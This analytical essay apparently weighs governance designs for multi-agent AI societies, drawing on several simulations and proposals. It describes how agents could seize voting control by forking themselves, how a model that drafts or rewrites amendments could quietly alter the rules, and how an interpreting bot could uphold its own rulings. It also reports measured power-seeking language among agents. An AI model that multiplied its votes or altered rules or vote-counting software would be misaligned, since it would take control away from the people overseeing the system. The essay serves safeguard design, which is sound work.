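The seed constitution of *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations of agent societies, requires 70% of all agents to approve an amendment. Under this constitution, agents should use independent judgment when they vote, and they may "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves". If every fork counted as an agent, a firm with ten agents would have more than 70% of the votes against four rivals with one agent each. A constitution that allows forking should therefore specify whether forks can vote.

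In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a society of seventeen agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister, over ten legislative sessions. They varied the electoral system, the charter and the style of debate, then searched what the agents said and wrote for signs that they were trying to keep power. Their index of this behaviour was 1.85 with a minimal charter and free debate. It fell to 0.92 when the agents received a charter of principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate.

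The results suggest that a charter can change how agents behave in debate, but part of the fall in the index may reflect a change in vocabulary, because the charter told agents to put public welfare first and the index looked for self-serving language. Srinivasan and Patapati also used few runs. More importantly for the five firms, no agent could create another, so the simulation tested institutions for a fixed electorate.

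Other simulations let agents rewrite their rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares constitutions produced by an outside evolutionary process with ones that agents write by voting. When agents write the rules, each can propose up to two changes per round, and they vote without debate. If a platform used the same limit, the fifth firm's agents could make 26 of the 34 proposals allowed each round.

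In *Project Sid* (2024), a simulation of large agent societies, a language model drafts amendments from the public's suggestions. After the agents vote, a model rewrites the constitution to reflect the result. Whoever controls either step could change the rules without creating new voters, for instance by replacing "each firm" with "each participant". The five firms should therefore vote on the exact text and have ordinary software check that the adopted version matches it.

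Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, would rely on an AI agent even more. He proposes that each online community write a constitution in plain language and let a bot run the community by it. The bot could conduct votes and apply vetoes, and a supermajority of members could override it. A platform that hosts many communities could also impose limits on all their constitutions. He presents the proposal reluctantly, as a way for people without technical skills to govern themselves, and he has not tested it.

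A bot that interprets the constitution might have to decide whether a copied agent is a "member". If it rules that copies are members and also counts the vote to override that ruling, the fifth firm's thirteen agents can uphold the ruling. The firms could still use such a bot for routine work, but neither the bot nor the agents should be able to change the list of voters or the software that counts override votes.
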